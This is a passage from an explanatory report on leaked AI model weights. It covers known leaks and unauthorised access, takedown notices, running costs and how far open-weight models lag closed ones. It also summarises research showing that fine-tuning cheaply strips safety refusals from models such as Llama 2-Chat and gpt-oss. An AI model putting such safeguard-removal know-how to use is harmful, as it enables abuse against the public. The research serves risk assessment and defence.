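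One of the results was Senku, whose model card, *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, lists a score of 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model understands emotions, with further results to come. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist quoted by VentureBeat, thought fine-tuned versions of Miqu might outperform GPT-4 "pretty soon". A single score reported by a model's own maker is not enough to tell whether any of them did.

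Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files, but Mensch commented there that the poster "might consider attribution". The watermark probably helped Mistral identify which customer the copy came from, although Mensch did not explain how the company knew. A watermark can help a developer decide whom to trust with future models, but it cannot stop anyone from running a leaked one.

Mistral released that next model, Mistral Large, on 26 February 2024 and kept its weights private. One commenter in the *Might consider attribution* thread had expected many of them to keep using the company's paid service anyway. Mistral AI has since announced many more models, including Mistral 3 in December 2025, and earlier that year it raised €1.7 billion from investors. The leak did not ruin the company, but neither Mensch's reply nor the press reports give figures for any sales it lost because of the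 leak.

### Files that appeared before a planned release

Some leaks only make weights available earlier than the developer planned. OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, but the files had reportedly appeared briefly on Hugging Face a few days earlier. One person who downloaded them reportedly could not run them at first. The story seems to rest on users' own posts, so the details are uncertain.

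If it is true, the likely explanation is that the public software for running models did not yet support the new design. This would be a small example of weights leaking without inference code. OpenAI's release solved the problem within days, so nobody found out how long outsiders would have needed without the developer's help, which they would not have had if the developer had never meant to publish.

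Stable Diffusion may have leaked early in a similar way in August 2022. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, the model reportedly appeared on 4chan before its release date, and users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. Stability AI then published the model, so the leak can account only for the abuse before the release.

### Two events of 2026 in which no weights escaped

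In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. About 40 companies received access so that they could strengthen their defences first. A handful of people in a private chat group also gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

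One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company, to guess the model's online location. Its members had reportedly used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the reports appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems.

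The group used a model running on computers controlled by Anthropic or its suppliers. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone copied the weights, although the headline calls the incident a leak. As with a stolen access key, Anthropic could end the group's use by cutting off its access, so the harm depends on how long Anthropic takes to notice. By 23 April, when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, that had already taken longer than a developer would like for a model it considered dangerous.

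In the other event, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant, through a packaging error. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, a machine-written summary of press reports, adds that the code revealed internal plans. Competitors could study this scaffolding and adapt it to other models, but the Claude models themselves stayed on the servers, so anyone who wanted to use Claude Code with them still needed an account.

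### What takedown notices achieve

NovelAI, Meta and Anthropic all relied on takedown notices under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A copyright owner can send a website a notice asking it to remove infringing material, and the website generally avoids liability if it complies. This gives the website a strong incentive to comply, which makes the procedure quick and cheap compared with a lawsuit.

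Copyright takedowns are also imprecise. After the Claude Code leak, Anthropic's notice to GitHub listed one repository and 96 copies of it. GitHub also blocked repositories belonging to programmers who had shared none of the leaked code, as Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports. Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the removals to the 96 copies, and the head of Claude Code said the wider effect was "not intentional". Meta's earlier notice covered 403 repositories, although its agent had looked at only a sample of the copies.

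Takedown notices also have legal limits. GitHub says it does not judge copyright disputes and mainly checks whether a notice meets the minimum requirements. A user who objects can send a counter-notice, and GitHub restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court. The procedure covers only copyrighted material. Source code clearly qualifies, but whether weights do is unsettled because a training program, not a person, produces the numbers. In its notice, Meta simply asserted that it owned the rights in LLaMA.

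Most importantly, developers have no common host to send a takedown notice to when people share the files over BitTorrent, although GitHub can remove a script that helps people find them. NovelAI had to complain about the same user twice within eight weeks of the theft. AACS LA's letters also failed, but it could still revoke keys, whereas developers of leaked models have only takedown notices.

Still, the notices can influence people who have something to lose. The user who asked whether a merged model contained NovelAI's weights wanted to avoid them, and a company with customers and lawyers would have stronger reasons to. Legal pressure can therefore protect part of a developer's business by keeping a leaked model out of openly sold products. It protects the public much less, because the risk of infringing copyright will not deter someone who wants a model for a crime.

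### The public record in October 2026

Few thefts of model weights are known, Reuters noted around 1 October 2026 in a report on letters that US Representative Ro Khanna had sent to AI firms. The break-ins at Fireworks AI may be a newer case, but this is uncertain.

The NovelAI case appears to be a confirmed, publicly documented theft. Hackers took the weights, and the company confirmed in its legal notices that the files were its own. Bengio and colleagues knew of no such theft, probably because they were reviewing general-purpose AI and NovelAI's model could only draw anime. LLaMA and Miqu were general-purpose language models, but people outside the company already had copies with the developers' permission, and at least in Miqu's case the leak came from one of them. The number of known thefts therefore depends on whether one counts small, specialised models and leaks by people with legitimate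 access.

The public knows about all three leaks because somebody posted the files, so any secret thefts would be missing from a list like this. People guess at what is missing. David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random chat group could get into Mythos, China must have done so already. He offered no evidence beyond that inference, and getting into a running model would not be the same as copying its weights.

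None of these cases involved a leading model of 2026. Hobbyists could run NovelAI's model and the smaller LLaMA models at home, which is why so many derivatives appeared so quickly. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so a leak would probably produce fewer derivatives, from better-funded groups. The leaked models were also too weak to help much with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The cases are some guide to how a developer's business recovers from a leak, but they include no example of a leaked model with seriously dangerous abilities.

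## Measurements of running cost and ageing

The largest AI models of 2026 do not fit on a home computer, so the value of a leaked copy depends partly on what it costs to run. It also depends on how soon people can legally download a model as good. Researchers have measured both, but only for models that are sold or published. Nobody has publicly tracked a leaked frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

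### What one copy costs to run

Two formulas give a rough answer:

- Memory for the weights = parameters × bytes per parameter
- Calculations per output token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Parameters here are weights, and tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The factor of 2 arises because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Only active parameters count because many large models divide most of their weights into blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. This saves computation but not memory, since the next token may go to any of the blocks.

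Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, its weights fill 1,050 GB. Eight Nvidia H200 chips have 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total, so the weights barely fit. The remaining 78 GB has to hold the intermediate results for every conversation in progress, and a few very long conversations could fill it.

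Newer chips have more memory. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives 144 GB for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT and 288 GB for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Rounding the weights from 8 bits to 4 halves the memory they need.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed at 8 bits | Chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 8, with 78 GB to spare | 4, with 39 GB to spare |
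| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 8, with 102 GB to spare | 4, with 51 GB to spare |
| Nvidia Rubin R200 | 288 GB | 4, with 102 GB to spare | 2, with 51 GB to spare |

Each output token takes about 98 billion calculations by the second formula. One Ascend 950DT can do about a million billion 8-bit calculations a second, so eight could produce at most about 82,000 tokens a second. A single user would get far fewer, because the chips also have to read 49 GB of active weights from memory for each token. At 4 terabytes a second per chip, eight chips could do this about 650 times a second, so one conversation would use less than 1% of their computing capacity.

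A service with many users can read a block of weights once and use it for several conversations, which makes each token cheaper. Someone running a stolen model alone pays for the same eight chips but leaves most of their capacity idle.

Chip rental prices vary with the provider and contract length. At $3 per chip per hour, a round number for illustration, eight chips cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. Running the model for a single weekend would cost a little over $1,000.

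Serving the public costs far more. A set of eight chips running at a tenth of its theoretical maximum produces about 700 million tokens a day, enough to give about 70,000 users 10,000 tokens each. Ten million users would need about 140 sets, or more than 1,100 chips, at about $30 million a year, not counting spare capacity for busy hours. By comparison, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI.

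These estimates are rough, but the difference in scale is large enough that considerable errors would not erase it. A small company or a well-funded criminal group could afford to run a private copy of a leaked model, but competing with the developer for the general public would take a data centre.

### Ord's argument about expensive inference

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) argued that weights could become less worth stealing as developers spend more on inference. Reasoning models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, so part of their ability comes from computation that a thief would have to pay for each time, even after getting the weights free.

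Ord considers a case in which training stays at about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while inference per task grows 100-fold. A thief who stole the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. Ord estimates that this cost falls about fourfold a year as training methods and chips improve. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $25 million to match after one year and about $6 million after two. Anyone who ran the stolen model at the scale of a leading service would spend much more on inference than they had saved on training.

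His rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pretraining, so a 100-fold increase in inference is worth about 25 times as much pretraining. Someone who copied the weights but could not afford the extra inference would go without that improvement, so the stolen weights would be worth more to a thief who could pay for it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-5 took about three times as much computation to train as GPT-4, and xAI's Grok 4 about 24 times as much. Epoch labels its estimates for the two newer models speculative. If they are roughly right, the weights of these models represent a larger investment than those in Ord's scenario.

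What a thief gains also depends on when the developer runs the inference. Ord's argument about theft applies to inference run while customers use the model. A developer can also run a model at length during training, keep its best answers, and train the next model to give such answers directly. The weights then contain the benefit, and a thief gets it without paying for that inference. Ord discusses this possibility separately and calls its effects more ambiguous.

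In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared the cost of open and closed models that performed about equally well on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that tasks both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These are list prices, which include each company's profit, so the difference in actual running cost may be smaller.

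Cheaper chips and faster inference software reduce the cost of running a leaked model. But much of the fall in prices comes from new models that do the same work with less computation, which doesn't make the old weights cheaper to run. After a few months, a newer open-weight model may cost less to use than the stolen one, leaving the thief little reason to run the stolen copy.

Compression helps the thief more directly. Rounding the weights to 4 bits halves the number of chips needed in the example above, and Miqu, which leaked from a Mistral customer, was still competitive in compressed form. The holder can also train a smaller model on the copy's outputs, and no provider can stop this by closing an account.

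Ord's argument is weakest against misuse that needs only one or a few copies of a model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes a test in which Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a small version of Zhipu's next model, public information on two known flaws, one of them in the Chrome browser. The model combined them into a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of security flaws. This took eight hours of model time, which cost $20.40, and 20 minutes of a person's attention. Harder work cost more, but an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could still produce working Firefox exploits for only about $1,000 each. A criminal who expects to earn more than that from an attack does not need to serve millions of users.

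The argument applies most strongly to a state that steals a model to speed up its own research. The state could want to run thousands of copies on long problems, but its computing power would limit how many it could run. 80,000 Hours puts US computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's. A Chinese laboratory could use a stolen American model, but probably not on the same scale as its developer.

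### When the architecture code is missing

The architecture code specifies how to combine the arrays of numbers in a weight file. The arrays' names and shapes reveal much of the design, but a thief without the code would still have to work out several things:

- How the model divides its attention, the part that relates each token to earlier ones. An array with 8,192 columns could be 64 units of 128 columns or 128 units of 64.
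- The activation function, a simple formula that the model applies to numbers as they pass between layers.
- How the model keeps track of the order of tokens.
- How many experts each token goes to, and how the model chooses them.
- The tokenizer, if it was not among the stolen files. The weights show how many tokens there are but not which piece of text each one stands for.

The thief can check a guess by running the model on ordinary text and measuring how well it predicts the next token. If the predictions are nonsense, something important is wrong. Small mistakes are harder to find because the model may still work, just less well.

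In a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one user thought that trying the standard activation functions one by one would not take long. Trying every combination of settings would be hopeless for a large model. Another user estimated the work at between many person-months and millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contained. The upper figure amounts to reinventing the developer's research. For comparison, the user recalled that Google's Gemma took a fair amount of work to run properly, even though engineers had a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code.

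These are informal guesses, and the range is too wide to plan around. The same user thought the problem unrealistic because they, like Banerjee, expected such a thief to get much of the rest too, as NovelAI's hackers did. Missing code could still delay people who receive only the weights from someone else, particularly if the design is unusual. A developer would be unwise to count on that delay, since one competent group could solve the problem and share the solution.

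### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126, GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150, and GPT-5.5 of April 2026 scores 158. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Without further training, a leaked model's score stays the same, so the model would fall behind the frontier at about that rate.

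Points on an index are hard to relate to sales or safety, so the more useful measurement for a leak is how long open-weight models, which anyone may download, take to match a given closed model. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI put the average at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they found the best open-weight model available and the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than it. They then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

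The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "not significantly better". Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6. That put it between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November, which scored 153.5. On scores alone, it was about five to eight months behind. But the score is uncertain, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. Edwards and Emberson allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the benchmark results and recalculating the index. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of the samples.

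This rule is generous, because a model that is probably worse can still count as equal. When the researchers required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag grew to six months. The size of the gap also supports the longer figure. The gap averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), and a frontier that rises 14 to 15 points a year takes six to seven months to gain that much.

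Six months may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the index can only include models with enough public results. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January 2023 at three months, so it seems to have grown slightly, though not enough to be sure of a trend.

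Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a shorter lag with another index. He measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. Two earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, were 71 and 130 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

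Part of the difference arises because Edwards and Emberson's average includes the time between releases, while Raschka's figures cover only release days. The gap between an open-weight model and its closed equivalent is smallest on the day the open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. By 3 December, the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached 93 days.

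The lag could also grow. Tom's Hardware reports estimates that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, could fall up to nine months behind. It attributes this to US restrictions that have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and to American developers making distillation more difficult. 80,000 Hours reports one estimate that Chinese companies would be about 13 months behind on computing power alone, and another that distillation closes roughly half the gap. If so, a developer that stops others from distilling its models also keeps a leaked copy valuable for longer.

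### The gap in cyber skills

AISI compared open-weight and closed models on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It chose GLM-5.2, from June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model in this area when it came out. AISI found that they were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

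The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older.

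For the second test, AISI built simulated company networks and measured how far each model could get through a complete attack. One network had about 20 computers and took 32 steps to attack, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks to test with. The networks also had no active defenders, so the test is better for comparing models than for predicting success against a real company.

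Later tests of newer models point towards the longer end of AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. It used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index, which Epoch built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models at offensive tasks.

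| Measurement | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
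| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Another general index, best open-weight model | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

### When similar performance reaches a home computer

The best open-weight models need data-centre chips too. In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year, according to Epoch AI's summary.

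Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B has about 27 billion parameters, so at 4 bits each its weights take up 13.5 GB and fit on a good gaming graphics card. The example with 1.05 trillion parameters needs 525 GB at the same precision. If a small model reaches the leaked model's level within a year, anyone with a gaming computer can have similar abilities without the leak or the expensive hardware.

It is uncertain whether the one-year figure still held at the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports a score of 20 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for Qwen 3.8-27B, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model. The difference is large, but we cannot tell from a single day's scores how many months it represents.

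### What the lag means for a leaked model

Most of these measurements put lawfully downloadable models three to seven months behind the frontier. After roughly that long, a leaked frontier model offers little that those models do not, at least in general ability. Without the leak, people would probably have got the same ability anyway, a few months later.

The developer's remaining advantage depends on how old the model was when it leaked. If a closed model goes on sale in January, its weights leak in March, and an open-weight model matches it in July, the leak gives outsiders a four-month head start. If the weights had been stolen three months before the model went on sale, the head start would have been nine months. Raschka points out that developers may reach a given score privately before releasing a model, so lags measured from public releases understate what someone could gain by stealing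 an unreleased one.

This limits part of the developer's loss. The developer would have faced free competition from July anyway, so the leak mainly affects sales between March and July. Those months can be valuable, because a model earns the most when nothing else is as good. A customer who moves to the leaked copy in April also may not come back.

This reasoning assumes that companies keep publishing strong models, which they have no obligation to do. Alibaba released its larger Qwen 4 only as a hosted service, and Meta did the same with Muse Spark after years of publishing its Llama models. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing, a leaked copy could remain the best model people can run themselves for much longer than seven months.

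The measurements also show only how old a closed model has to be for an open-weight one to match it today. A developer whose model has just leaked wants to know how long open-weight models will take to match it, and the two figures are the same only if the lag stays constant. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

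### What average lags leave out

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on its general index since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap could vary more between individual skills, because the index combines them, so a particular dangerous skill could arrive earlier or later than the average suggests.

Writing exploits is one such skill. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders who had early access to Mythos Preview from April 2026 found more than 10,000 flaws. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, came out in August. Kumari reports that on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On this test, it had almost caught up after four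 months, although Barry's index puts it six to seven months behind.

The ExploitBench scores come from Anthropic, which sells closed models and has a commercial interest in how people see open-weight rivals. Still, they suggest that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attackers would have had its exploit-writing ability about four months sooner, when defenders had only begun to use their head start. For a model like that, a few months could matter more than the developer's lost sales.

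The skill can also appear suddenly. In another Anthropic test, of taking control of a program, GLM-5.3 solved 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 had solved none two months earlier. A small rise in an average score could include a change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding, and an attacker may only need to succeed once.

The other limit is that a model does not get weaker when it falls behind the frontier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. If customers will pay for work at that level, they may also accept an older leaked model that can do it, provided it is cheap to run and they are willing to take the legal risk.

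Attackers also don't run out of targets for an old model. When a software maker publishes the code for a security fix, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was and attack people who have not yet received the update. The October 2026 report listed by Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six releases of Firefox. The developer's newer models can help software makers find flaws and deliver updates faster, but each update protects users only from the flaws it fixes, and attackers can use the same old model to study the next fix.

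## Fine-tuning experiments on weights that outsiders hold

People who have a leaked model's weights can fine-tune them to remove safeguards, so that the model stops refusing harmful requests, or to improve the model's capabilities. In experiments, removing safeguards has cost little and worked reliably. Improving capabilities is harder, and how much harder depends on what the model has already learned.

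### Why fine-tuning can be cheap

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way as the original training, but on far fewer examples. Engineers call each round of adjustment a step.

Training every weight takes about four times as much memory as loading the model, because training software typically stores four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, the latest correction, a running average of past corrections, and a running average of their squares.

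Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost. Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the original weights unchanged and trained a small add-on instead. Most of a model's weights are in large rectangular arrays. For each array, the software trains two thin ones, multiplies them together to get a full-sized array of adjustments, and adds the result to the original. If the original has *m* rows and *n* columns, and the thin arrays have a width of *r*, then:

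- Weights in the original array = *m* × *n*
- Numbers to train = *r* × (*m* + *n*)

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a width of 8. At that width, the add-on for a 4,096-by-4,096 array has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the array's roughly 16.8 million weights.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can reduce the number of trained values by a factor of 10,000 on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Memory use falls only threefold because the computer still has to hold the original weights. Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on four families of models, and it worked at least as well as training every weight.

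Rounding the original weights saves more memory. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) puts the minimum for a model with 70 billion weights at 35 GB when each weight takes 4 bits. Running the model at that precision takes the same amount of memory for the weights. Training needs some extra memory for intermediate results, but an outsider who can afford to run a leaked model can probably afford to fine-tune it.

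The add-on is also a small file that its maker can publish separately from the model. Anyone else with the same leaked weights can then download it and skip the training.

### Removing safeguards

Early experiments showed that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can make a safety-trained model follow harmful instructions. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten such examples for less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 new harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The share of answers that scored 5 rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and 100 examples raised it to 80.0%.

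OpenAI kept GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights, so the researchers had to upload their examples to the company's fine-tuning service. As far as they knew, the service's checks did not flag the examples. OpenAI could improve those checks after the researchers reported the problem. If the weights had leaked, anyone with a copy could have fine-tuned them without any checks.

Qi and colleagues measured harmful answers, while Lermen and colleagues measured refusals, using Llama 2-Chat 70B, then Meta's largest chat model. They spent less than $200 on generating training examples and renting a single chip. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%), while the fine-tuned version refused five (0.6%). The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 62% to 63% after fine-tuning, so the training did no obvious damage. The researchers did not publish their examples or exact method,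 to make the work harder to repeat.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless instructions from Stanford's Alpaca dataset, the share of answers with the worst score for harmfulness rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. A company that adapts a model for its own work could therefore make it less safe without meaning to.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals from newer models with more safety training. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion weights that reasons at length before it answers. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested how others could modify it, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it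 kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Experiment | Model | Harmful examples | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | Worst-scoring answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 | Not stated | Worst-scoring answers rose from 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Not published | Under $200 | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% |
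| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Not published | Not stated separately | Refusals fell to nearly 0% |

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 trials per kind to find the most effective settings. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. To ensure the tampered models were still useful, they counted only those that lost no more than 10% of their score on a general test.

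Tampering raised the harmfulness scores of all 21 models above 0.74, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had specially trained to resist tampering. Without the 10% limit, some models scored even higher but had lost so much ability that they might not have been much help to a criminal.

These 21 models are tiny compared with the leading models of 2026, but size does not seem to offer much protection, since models with 70 and 120 billion weights lost their refusals just as easily. Thousands of models on Hugging Face are tagged as having had their safeguards removed, which suggests that removing them is now routine. If refusals are a model's only protection, its developer should assume that they will disappear soon after a leak.

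### Adding capability

Removing refusals gives the holder only what the model can already do. To compare ways of making a model more capable, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*.
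2. Apply the improvement and measure the score again.
3. Estimate *C′*, the computation that ordinary training would need to reach the higher score without the improvement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

If the improved model does as well as an unimproved one trained with five times as much computation, the gain is 5.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Extra cost of each answer |
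|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts and mathematics | About 0.1% | None |
| WebGPT: training to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | None |
| Verification: rating 100 candidate solutions and choosing the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | About 200 times the original cost |
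| InstructGPT: training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, but none on many other tests | About 0.31% | None |

Toolformer had 6.7 billion weights but beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computation to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold.

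"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reports that most of the improvements it studied raised test performance as much as using over five times more training compute would. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The paper estimates that the computation for GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, which many companies could afford. However, it takes its data from other papers, leaves out labor costs, and does not establish how much several improvements would add together. A large gain on one test is also weak evidence of gains on other tasks.

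Outsiders probably cannot repeat these gains on a finished model that leaks today. GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, which left InstructGPT a lot of room to improve on it. Developers now do much more of this training, and Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Outsiders who obtain a finished model's weights therefore get the benefit of the developer's fine-tuning, but have fewer easy improvements left to make.

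### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous a capable group could make gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars, who could do substantial extra training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then did this training themselves with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software, removing the model's refusals and trying to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

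For biology, the researchers trained the model to answer specialist questions using a web browser. They compared the result with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. At the time, o3 was one of the leading closed models.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
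|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that textbooks often leave out | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | Too close to all three to separate |
| Troubleshooting experiments from unpublished instructions | Worse | Clearly better |

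On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It did better than human experts on the long answers but worse at finding errors in laboratory instructions, even after training aimed at that skill.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and to removing refusals. The released model scored zero on the long answers because it refused to give them, so much of the apparent gain there came from removing a safeguard. A higher score after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of new knowledge unless researchers account for refusals.

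The original model never refused in the hacking tests, so refusals did not complicate those results. The researchers trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and tested it on harder ones meant for professionals. Its score rose too little to rule out chance and remained below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints. Other methods added no more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and training on more hacking challenges did not fix them.

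OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even after this training, the model did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology or hacking. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had an interest in this result. However, the comparison with other open-weight models was partly unfavourable to gpt-oss, because the researchers did not give those models the same extra training, which might have improved them too.

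The study is better evidence of how much one finished model could gain from extra training than of how dangerous open-weight models are now. GLM-5.3, published a year later, can write working exploits for web browsers. Yet *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

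### Does the training add ability or reveal it?

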